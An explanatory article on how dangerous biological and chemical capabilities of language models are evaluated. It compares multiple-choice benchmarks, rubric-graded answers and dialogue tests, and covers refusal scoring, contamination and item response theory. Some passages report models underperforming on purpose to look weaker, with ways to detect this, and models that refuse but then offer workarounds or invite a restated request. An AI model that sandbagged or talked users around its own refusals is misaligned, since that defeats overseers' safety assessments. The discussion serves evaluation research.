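# Open-ended dialogue evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities and how they compare with static benchmarks

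## What fixed question sets and open-ended evaluations test

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that could materially help a person cause large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Most of them test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in one of two broad ways. Testers can put a fixed set of questions to every model and count the right answers, or they can talk with the model, follow up on what it writes and judge the help it gives. A fixed question set is cheap to run and easy to repeat. A conversation is closer to real use, but it has no answer key and will differ somewhat from tester to tester.

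*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint that had kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A novice who is told how uranium enrichment works still has no centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear programme may already have much of what the novice lacks, so the same explanation could help it more. A test result therefore means little unless the tester specifies whom the model would be helping, and to do what.

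### Who tests, and what depends on the result

Developers test their own models and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, as do outside groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give a reason for outside testing, which is that developers have some incentive to test too little or to underreport because a worrying result brings extra safety work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, names several policies that rely on the results, including the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

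Most company policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, written down in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Ho and Berg found that companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a lower threshold at meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Anthropic and OpenAI also set a higher one at meaningful help to well-resourced experts. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. The definitions can change, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains them in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety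 rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A developer can apply the safeguards tied to a capability threshold before anyone has shown that a model crosses it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk they were for. Developers can also hold a model back until it passes a safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public. Test findings can also lead a developer to change the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reported that an early variant of the model, with its outer filters off, hardly ever refused one class of hazardous request, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all.

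### Answer format and interaction

In this field, "open-ended" can describe either the answer or the exchange, which causes a good deal of confusion. An open-ended answer is one the model writes in its own words instead of picking from a list. In an open-ended exchange, the tester's next message depends on the model's last one. A test can have open-ended answers without an open-ended exchange.

A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of prompts, which may call for multiple-choice or written answers. In a dialogue evaluation, a person or a program simulating a user converses with the model, basing each message on the model's previous answer. The table shows how the main types of evaluation would use the same harmless laboratory problem, a pH meter whose reading will not settle.

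| Type | What the model does | Prompts | The pH meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | Picks one of several listed options | Fixed | Which of these four faults best explains a slow drift? |
| Multiple-response question | Selects every correct statement and no incorrect one | Fixed | Which of these five steps would help to steady the reading? |
| Open-answer question | Writes free text | Fixed | The reading has drifted for ten minutes. Explain the likely causes and the order in which to check them. |
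| Dialogue evaluation | Writes free text over many turns | Depend on the last answer | The tester describes the drift, tries the model's advice to soak the electrode, comes back to say that an hour's soak changed nothing, and asks what to do now. |

Software can mark the first two types automatically. Free text needs a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain or avoid, with the points for each item. For the pH meter example, a rubric might give one point for mentioning a dry electrode and another for mentioning stale calibration solution, and take one off for advising the user to rub the glass bulb hard. A specialist or an autograder (a language model that scores free-text answers) can apply the rubric.

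An open-answer question is static because its prompt is fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice question. SecureBio uses the term this way in its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which groups multiple-response tests and rubric-graded open-answer tests under "static evaluations". A separate part covers about 22 hours of open-ended conversations that three specialists with doctorates had with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test called "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" for a biology model. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI explained in an earlier model report that it had turned this multiple-choice test into a written one to make it harder and more realistic. Despite the test's name, nobody converses with the model in it. A script of five messages would not count as a dialogue either if the tester sent all five in the same order regardless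 of the model's replies.

Other writers define these terms differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a benchmark as a test that is easy to repeat, so its benchmarks can include open-ended questions. Ho and Berg use the word only for closed questions that software marks automatically. They estimate that benchmarks made up about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations in 2025, and that half excludes written-answer tests. The Forum also has a category for red-team exercises, which are interactive, adversarial sessions that often simulate misuse and probe the safeguards. Dialogue evaluations overlap with these but need not be adversarial, since the tester may only want to know how good the model's help is.

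Selecting answers can be harder for a model than writing them. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, has multiple-choice, multiple-response and open-answer versions, and Ho and Berg point out that models found the multiple-response version the hardest. The difficulty of guessing is probably part of the reason. A blind guess among four options succeeds one time in four, while five statements of which at least one is true allow 31 different selections, only one of which is correct.

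### Knowledge, capability, uplift and willingness

A test in any format can measure quite different things. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological evaluations into tests of what a model knows, what it can do with that knowledge on research-like tasks, whether it answers at all, and whether it changes what people achieve.

A model shows knowledge when it can state what a reference electrode is, and the applied capability that research needs when it can work out from a description of a meter's drift that the calibration solution has gone stale. Uplift is how much more people achieve with the model than without it, where those without it usually have only internet access. If 70 of 100 students get the meter working with the model's help and 55 of 100 do so with a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues,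 2026) argues that harmful uplift should be a core measure of AI safety and criticizes current practice for relying mainly on static benchmarks and red-teaming instead.

A high result on one quantity in this list does not guarantee a high result on the next. A model may know the textbook and still misinterpret a failed experiment. It may interpret the experiment correctly and still add nothing for a student who would have found the same advice online, or who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words and usually gained by doing. Part of it is physical, such as touch and timing, and a text-based test hardly measures that part. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with the help of models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall uplift, though results on some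 subtasks suggested a possible gain.

Willingness is separate from all of these, because a model can refuse to give an answer that it is able to give. The refusal can come from the model itself or from a content filter around it. OpenAI provided a clear example in autumn 2026. On a test of biorisk knowledge, its main model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model works, and OpenAI gave the biology version no further training. The difference in what the models would answer almost certainly explains the 15-point gap in their scores.

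Anyone who reports a score has to decide what to do with the refusals. Suppose a model faces *N* questions, refuses *r* of them and gets *c* right. There are three natural scores:

- *c* / *N*, which treats a refusal as a wrong answer
- *c* / (*N* − *r*), which leaves refused questions out
- (*c* + *r*) / *N*, which treats a refusal as a right answer

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, it scores 60% when refusals count as wrong, 75% when they are excluded, and 80% when they count as correct. If the model's answers are stable, its score without refusals would be between 60% and 80%. The 75% figure assumes that the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the rest, which is doubtful when the model refuses the most specialised ones.

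How refusals are scored can decide which side of a threshold a model lands on. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 78.3%, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct. (The increase is smaller than the 9.4% refusal rate, presumably because the score uses the most frequent of 32 answers to each question and the refusal rate does not.) SecureBio excludes refused responses, and warns in its GPT-6.2 report that the result describes the questions the model answered, not the help users get from the released product with its safeguards. That result is suited to measuring capability, but not what the public can obtain. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly treats safeguard tests as a separate class, and notes that many of the other tests take place before the developer has added mitigations.

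Refusal rates can also be misleading. In one planning task, SecureBio found that every run of GPT-5.5 included a statement of refusal, but the answers still earned credit because the model then offered an "alternative" that met much of the original request. A tester who sorted transcripts by their opening sentence would count every run as a refusal.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A rule-out test can show that a capability is absent, and a rule-in test can show that it is present, but few tests do both. A rule-out test checks, in an easier form, for knowledge that the harmful task requires, so a model that fails the test cannot do the task. Passing doesn't show that the model can do the task, which may require much more than the test does. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score on their multiple-choice set probably lacks the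 knowledge for misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a tester registers in advance how to interpret a model's score. A score below 60%, the level of novices with at most an undergraduate science background, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for that ability and would call for further tests, because the questions are multiple-choice and so probably much easier than giving real help in the lab. Other tests base their threshold on an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions under stated conditions.

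The industry relied on arguments of this kind for some years. Lawrence Chan of METR, an evaluation non-profit, told the newsletter Transformer for its article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety. This approach fails once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. High scores on a saturated rule-out test can't rule out a dangerous capability, but they don't show that a model has one either.

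A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks a capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that testers can readily show that a model can do something but rarely show with statistical rigour that it cannot. They treat the claim of absence as a hypothesis test against a stated success rate. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will fail 299 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so a tester needs 299 straight failures to exclude a 1% success rate at the customary 5% level. A low score is also weak evidence of what a model can do if the model is refusing or if the testers used poor elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort intended to bring out its best performance.

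Open-ended conversations, by contrast, are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A single transcript in which a model gives correct, specific and usable guidance shows that it can give such guidance, though not that a novice could act on it. A tester's failure to get such guidance is weaker evidence that the model can't give it, because a more skilful tester might have got further.

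### Why most of the evidence concerns biology

McCaslin and colleagues limit the first version of their standard to chemistry and biology because national security and law enforcement bodies have long studied misuse in these fields, and because there seems to be more agreement about where the capability thresholds should lie than there is for many other risks. These fields are also a good place to look for evidence on dialogue. Laboratory biology still requires materials, equipment and manual work, so a model mostly helps by advising a person, who tries the advice, gets a puzzling result and comes back with another question. In cybersecurity, a tester can instead connect the model to a practice network and see whether it breaks in, with no human in between.

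## Deciding what a fixed question set can settle

Fixed question sets are most useful for comparisons. A tester can run the same set on each new release, on rival companies' models and on human specialists, and can repeat it until the random variation in a model's answers averages out. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores on more than a dozen measures, for models from nine companies over more than three years. Such a record would be hard to build from conversations, because SecureBio's specialists talked with GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours, and at that rate 27 models would take nearly 600 hours.

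The sampling error of a fixed set is also easy to calculate. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 86% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on 1,273 questions and about 12 points on 32.

A score on a fixed question set doesn't establish what it measures. A model can get a question right by guessing, ruling out the wrong options, spotting a clue in their wording, or remembering the answer from its training data.

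### WMDP and the correction for guessing

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice question set that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its writers first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote four-option questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Because anyone can download it, Li and colleagues removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it.

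The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is then *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of the coding model CWM, gives WMDP scores for CWM and three other models. The table adds the corrected figures.

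| Model | Biology (1,273 questions) | Corrected | Chemistry (408 questions) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 81.9% | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 81.7% | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 77.6% | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 54.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 70.8% | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 52.8% |

The correction adjusts every score by the same rule, so it can't change the order of the models. It matters when a tester compares scores across formats or with an absolute threshold. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses an expert baseline of 60.5% on the biology questions as part of a warning line for hazardous knowledge. After correction, that baseline is about 47%. All four models in the table are well above it on either scale, and none of them was the strongest model of its time, so WMDP can no longer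 rule out hazardous knowledge in many models.

The correction assumes that test-takers either know the answer or know nothing, which is rarely true. Suppose a student is asked which of four faults makes a pH meter drift slowly. She doesn't know, but she does know that a flat battery blanks the display and that a loose cable makes the reading jump, so she rules those out and guesses between the other two. Over many such questions she would score 50%, and her corrected score would imply that she knew a third of the answers, though she knew none. Elimination does take some knowledge, but someone troubleshooting a real meter has no list of four faults to narrow down, and neither does a model advising them.

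### Clues in the options

The correction also fails when the options themselves give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developer removes such text from the training data. It reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The standard correction lowers this only to 28%, though the strategy requires no knowledge of biology.

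O'Brien and colleagues then gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, and all three got the same 405 questions right, which is 32% of the set. If all three had guessed at random, they would all have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. The researchers dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version.

Some of that success probably reflects knowledge. If one option is a true statement about how a virus copies itself and the other three are false, a well-read model can pick the true one without seeing the question. Dropping all 405 questions therefore removes some that do test biology, along with those that have poorly written options. The longest-answer result is better evidence of clues in the options, because that rule uses only length.

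A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text scored 73% on the questions they dropped and 43% on those they kept. The model with the strictest filtering scored 49% and 35%. The dropped questions may also be easier. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version in which the model receives the question without the list of options, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. A tester who had only the ordinary score, about 40% on the full set, might have concluded that the models had still learned a fair amount despite the filtering.

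Adding more answer options may not stop a model from finding the right answer without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested on items not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where blind guessing yields only 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 19% and 34%. A language model wrote the additional wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the right one. They also caution that a model that sees the question doesn't necessarily use such clues, so these scores may overstate how much any particular model relies on them.

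Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching, in which the model answers in free text and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested it on hard mathematics problems, where software can establish whether an answer is right, and measured agreement with Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Multiple-choice marking reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer unaided. A large model reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 with one. Even a very small model reached 0.97 as a matcher. On other benchmarks, switching to answer matching cost no more than using multiple choice. It changed the ranking of several models and showed that models still had room to improve on sets that had looked nearly saturated.

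Answer matching works only if the question is specific enough to have one right answer that the model could infer. "Which part of the pH meter has failed?" might be specific enough, but "Explain the likely causes and the order in which to check them" is not, because several good answers would differ from any single reference answer.

### Multiple-response questions and the Virology Capabilities Test

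Multiple-response questions still list answer options but make guessing nearly useless. A model that guesses at random on each of five statements gets all five right with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Elimination also helps less, because ruling out one statement gives little information about the other four.

The format also exaggerates differences in knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-statement questions right. At 90% per statement it gets 59%, and at 95% it gets 77%. Errors in the answer key compound in the same way. If one statement in fifty has the wrong key, about a tenth of the questions will mark the correct answer wrong, and a perfect virologist would score about 90%.

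SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known set with a multiple-response version. Expert virologists average about 22% on its 322 questions. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks AI results on the test, each question presents an experimental scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find online.

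Models passed the experts quickly. Justen found that the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, by which time OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, at 48%. SecureBio later tested a model before its release and reported that it exceeded all of SecureBio's expert human scores, though the model's strong results on longer, multi-step tasks were less conclusive.

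The two-to-one ratio between the model's score and the experts' owes a lot to all-or-nothing marking, which gives credit for a question only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 22% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and the model's 48% to about 86%. The model would then be wrong on about one statement in seven, and the experts on about one in four. That is still a clear lead, and with 322 questions the sampling error on 48% is only about 5 points.

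### The same questions with and without options

Researchers rarely put the same dangerous-capability question to the same model in both formats. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) did so for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*. They tested whether models can pick suitable software for a biological design task, which normally takes some expertise.

They wrote 61 questions, of which 32 describe only a function, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 set the task in a scenario with a specific aim and some degree of risk. Each question had a multiple-choice version, in which the model had to pick one tool from a numbered list of 53 tool names, and an open version, in which it had to name a tool itself. Seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and three developers of open-weight models each answered all 122 prompts three times, with access to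 web search.

Some questions had several right answers. In the multiple-choice version, any listed tool that the researchers had judged suitable earned the point. The open version also accepted other tools if specialists on the team, with the help of a literature review, judged them suitable and specific enough. A model that named a broad suite of software did not earn the point.

On the 32 questions without a scenario, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven did slightly better with the list than without it. Claude Opus 4.7 lost points to denials, the researchers' term for both refusals by the model and blocks by a content filter. Every model was less accurate on the scenario questions, though the list usually still helped. Denials were much more common on these questions, especially among the closed models, but they don't explain the whole drop, because models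 that answered nearly everything also did worse. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to context, because Lee and colleagues wrote the scenario questions separately instead of adding context to the first 32, and the new questions may be harder in other ways.

The length of the list could partly explain why the options helped so little. Suppose a model can name a suitable tool unaided 78% of the time and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options and one right answer, guessing would raise its score to 83.5%. With 53 options, the score would reach only 78.4%, or about 80% if five of the tools were suitable. If guessing were the only advantage of having a list, we would therefore expect a small gap between scores with and without the options. Bare names also offer little help to a model that looks for the longest or most detailed answer.

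There are other explanations, and the study's results can't show which is right. The open version gave credit for tools that weren't on the list, which would raise the open scores and narrow the gap whatever the length of the list. Web search may have let the models assemble their own list of candidates. The sample is also small. At a score of 80%, 32 questions leave a standard error of about 7 points, so a slight difference for one model could easily be chance. All seven models differed in the same direction, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if each result were an independent coin toss, but the results aren't independent because the models answered the same 32 questions. Settling the matter would require giving the same questions with 4, 10 and 53 options, and marking the open answers against the 53 tools alone.

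Answer options gave a very misleading picture of what the model could produce in mathematics, but barely changed the picture in RAND's test. This is probably because a model that can't solve an equation can often try each option and see which one fits, whereas a bare name on a list gives it nothing to check against the question. Where a question only calls for the name of a tool, the cheaper multiple-choice format seems to do nearly as well.

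Neither format allowed a follow-up after a refusal. While developing the test, Lee and colleagues saw one model decline a risky request and then offer to help if the user restated the aim as a harmless one. A test with fixed prompts would record only the refusal.

### Contamination

A model's training data may contain the questions and their answers. If the model has memorised the answers to a share *q* of the questions, its score rises from *s* to *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. For example, memorising the answers to a fifth of the questions raises a score of 50% to 60%. The tester can't correct for this because *q* is unknown.

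Dates can sometimes rule out contamination. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 among their three models because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. Llama 3.3 scored 54.7% from the options alone, the highest of the three. It can hardly have memorised the answers, so the options must have helped it.

The main defence for newer models is to keep the questions private. Scale AI has done this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with the US government's AI testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that models overfit to tests that circulate widely. Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three new unpublished question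 sets, on molecular biology, human pathogens and biology more generally. Lee and colleagues held back their questions on biological tools for the same reason.

Outsiders can't check private questions for a wrong answer key or for options that give away the answer. Ho and Berg complain that they know very little about the quality of most biological evaluations that their makers haven't described publicly. A developer could reduce this problem by letting outside specialists inspect a sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

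### Saturation and item response theory

According to Ho and Berg, the publicly described biological risk benchmarks have all saturated rapidly, including those whose makers worked hard to capture practical laboratory skill. Requiring written answers doesn't prevent rapid saturation. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) gave models detective stories from a tabletop game and marked their free-text solutions. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%.

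An average score hides the fact that a set can be saturated in some places and not in others. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, looks at each question, or item, separately. It estimates an ability *θ* for every test-taker and, for every item, a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a right answer is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

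where *c* is the chance of guessing right, which is near zero for open answers and about 0.25 for four options. Difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker who can't guess has an even chance. Discrimination is how steeply the probability rises around that point. The table uses invented numbers for two models, with abilities 1 and 2, on three open-answer items.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weaker model | Stronger model |
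|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard and clear | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Hard and vague | 1.5 | 0.3 | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The easy item doesn't separate the two models, and a hundred more like it would hardly help. The hard and clear item separates them by 36 points. If it had four options and the models guessed whenever they didn't know, the gap would shrink to 27 points, which is another drawback of the multiple-choice format. Difficulty alone doesn't make an item useful, since the vague item is just as hard but separates the models by only 7 points, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous or its answer key is doubtful. Without guessing, the information that an item gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), so an item that a model gets right 99% of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as it would if the model got it right 50%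 of the time.

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted such a model to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. Three fixed tests of 25 items each gave ability estimates very close to those from the full set, so most of the items were redundant for estimating ability. The benchmarks mostly test refusals and truthfulness rather than biology, but biology question sets probably contain similar redundancy. In 41 pairs of models with matching abilities, the two models typically disagreed on about a thousand individual items, a difference that average scores don't show.

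Response patterns can also reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, which matters when a developer wants to use a low score to rule out a danger. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones looks suspicious. Rivera and colleagues tested detection on models they had instructed to underperform. With a false alarm rate of 10% on honest cases, they caught 90% of the runs in which a model did badly only on chosen categories. A model that did worse in every category looked like a weaker model, so they had to compare it with its own earlier results, which caught 84% of such runs. A model trained to hide its ability would probably be harder to catch.

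A statistical model fitted to benchmark results may not measure the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The research institute Ai2 ran a version of the analysis that allows for several abilities and found that WMDP scores tracked general reasoning more closely than safety. A new model may therefore score higher on WMDP because it reasons better through exam questions in general, without having learned anything new about pathogens.

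RAND applied item response theory to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers concluded that many of the tasks no longer give any information about current models. A "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates the models, and the newest ones have improved mainly on difficult tasks that the researchers theorise are relevant to real-world risk. That relevance is a judgment about the content of the tasks. Item response theory can show that a question separates strong models from weak ones, but not that the skill it tests would help anyone cause harm.

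A tester can keep using an old set by cutting it down to the questions that the best current models still get wrong some of the time. Finding those questions requires each model's answer to each question, not just its overall score. The estimates of which questions are still hard also need refitting as new models arrive, because they depend on the models used to make them. The expert baseline has to be recalculated for the remaining questions too. Specialists' average on the full set includes the easy questions, so comparing it with a model's score on only the hard ones would make the model look worse than it is.

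## Deciding when a dialogue is needed

Static benchmarks score each answer separately, even when their questions are hard enough to distinguish the strongest models. Someone using a model for a practical project needs a series of answers that are good enough together, and can ask again when one fails. A tester who wants to know how far that person would get with the model's help has to decide whether fixed questions can replace a dialogue.

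### The argument for conversation

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument that they can't goes roughly as follows:

1. People who use a model on a project ask follow-up questions, which depend on the last answer and on what happened when they tried it.
2. A project is a chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin it.
3. A model may bring up things that the user didn't know to ask about.
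4. A fixed question set tests separate questions that someone else has already worked out how to ask.
5. Therefore a model's accuracy on fixed questions can overstate or understate how much it would help with a project.

Accuracy on a static benchmark can overstate how much a model helps a user, because small error rates add up over many steps. It can also understate the help, because in a dialogue the user can get a bad answer corrected and the model can volunteer information the user didn't ask for. Suppose a student asks only how to clean the electrode of a drifting pH meter. A helpful model might ask how old her calibration solution is and find a fault she hadn't considered. A test question about the same meter usually includes all the relevant symptoms, because its writer already knows the answer.

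Seth Donoughe, a former director of SecureBio's AI group, observes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientific work increasingly comes from a scientist and a model together, with feedback in both directions, so measuring the model alone can mislead.

Fixed questions can mislead, but a dialogue evaluation would mislead less only if its conversations resembled real ones, particularly in what the user knows, notices and thinks to report. A specialist's conversation with a model may be a poor guide to what a novice would get from the same model.

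### Errors along a chain of steps

Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much conversation could matter. Suppose a project has *n* steps, the model's first advice on each step is right with probability *a*, and the conversation catches and repairs a share *r* of the errors. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

*P* = (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

With ten steps, 90% accuracy on each step and no repairs, the chance that the whole project comes out right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the conversation repairs half the errors, accuracy on each step rises to 95% and the chance for the whole project rises to 60%. The table gives the results for other values, also with ten steps.

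| Accuracy of first advice | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all be right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and its users can repair four in five of its errors, they will complete the task 66% of the time. With a model that is 90% accurate but whose users can repair only half of its errors, they will complete it 60% of the time. A fixed question set would rank the second model higher because it doesn't measure how often users can repair errors.

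Repairs also affect rule-out tests. Say a tester wants to be confident that a model would get a user through all ten steps less than 5% of the time. Without repairs, any accuracy below about 74% per step would be low enough. If users can repair half the errors, the limit drops to about 48%. A model that scored 60% would meet the first limit but exceed the second. A tester who sets a threshold from single answers should therefore allow for some repairs, or run dialogues to measure how many errors users repair.

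These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. A model that gives bad advice on all ten steps of one project in ten, and perfect advice on every other project, is right 90% of the time on each step, and 90% of its projects succeed. A model that makes exactly one error in every project, equally often at each step, has the same accuracy per step, but without repairs none of its projects succeeds. An accuracy of 90% per step is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from zero to 90%, and 35% is the rate that independence would give.

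Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because a model that has misunderstood what the user is trying to do will get several steps wrong. That would make overall success more common than 35%. But steps also differ in difficulty, which average accuracy doesn't show. If a model is right 99% of the time on nine steps and 9% of the time on the tenth, its average accuracy is still 90%, but with independent errors it completes all ten steps only about 8% of the time.

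The repair rate also varies, depending partly on whether the student notices the error. If the model's advice makes the pH meter's display go blank, she will go straight back to the model, but if it leaves her with a steady but wrong reading, she may never raise the problem. Even if she does ask again, the model may repeat its mistake because it still lacks the information it needed the first time. Conversation can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If a model starts at 90% accuracy, and conversation repairs half its errors but changes one in 18 of its right answers to a wrong one, its accuracy stays at 90%.

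The formula also leaves out the user's own mistakes. If she carries out each step properly only 90% of the time, the 60% success rate falls to 21%. Much of the dispute over biological weapons is about how often a novice would make such mistakes and whether a model could help her avoid them.

### Brent and McKelvey's dialogues

In their June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey use actual conversations to argue that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger. They say assessors wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and rely on benchmarks that miss the help a model can give to non-experts and to people who already have some skill. RAND published a revised version in December 2025 as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

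Developers have relied on the first assumption. In its report on the o1 models, OpenAI said that they did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace" (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*). If that premise is wrong, a model could be much more dangerous than the report implied without scoring any higher on OpenAI's tests.

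Brent and McKelvey counter the premise with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Despite having no formal scientific training, he carried out complex chemical syntheses with the help of online material. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that discusses the RAND version, describes him obtaining his own inputs, choosing between alternatives, working around practical constraints and repeatedly troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also review earlier efforts to write down how to produce viruses.

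From these examples they list "elements of success", which are things that a goal-directed technical project requires and that a language model can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. The framework starts with what the user will need for the project, whereas most question sets sample from a body of knowledge. For the pH meter, a tester using this approach would check whether the model can help the student find fresh calibration solution, choose a substitute if the usual one is out of stock, calibrate the meter and recognise a failed calibration.

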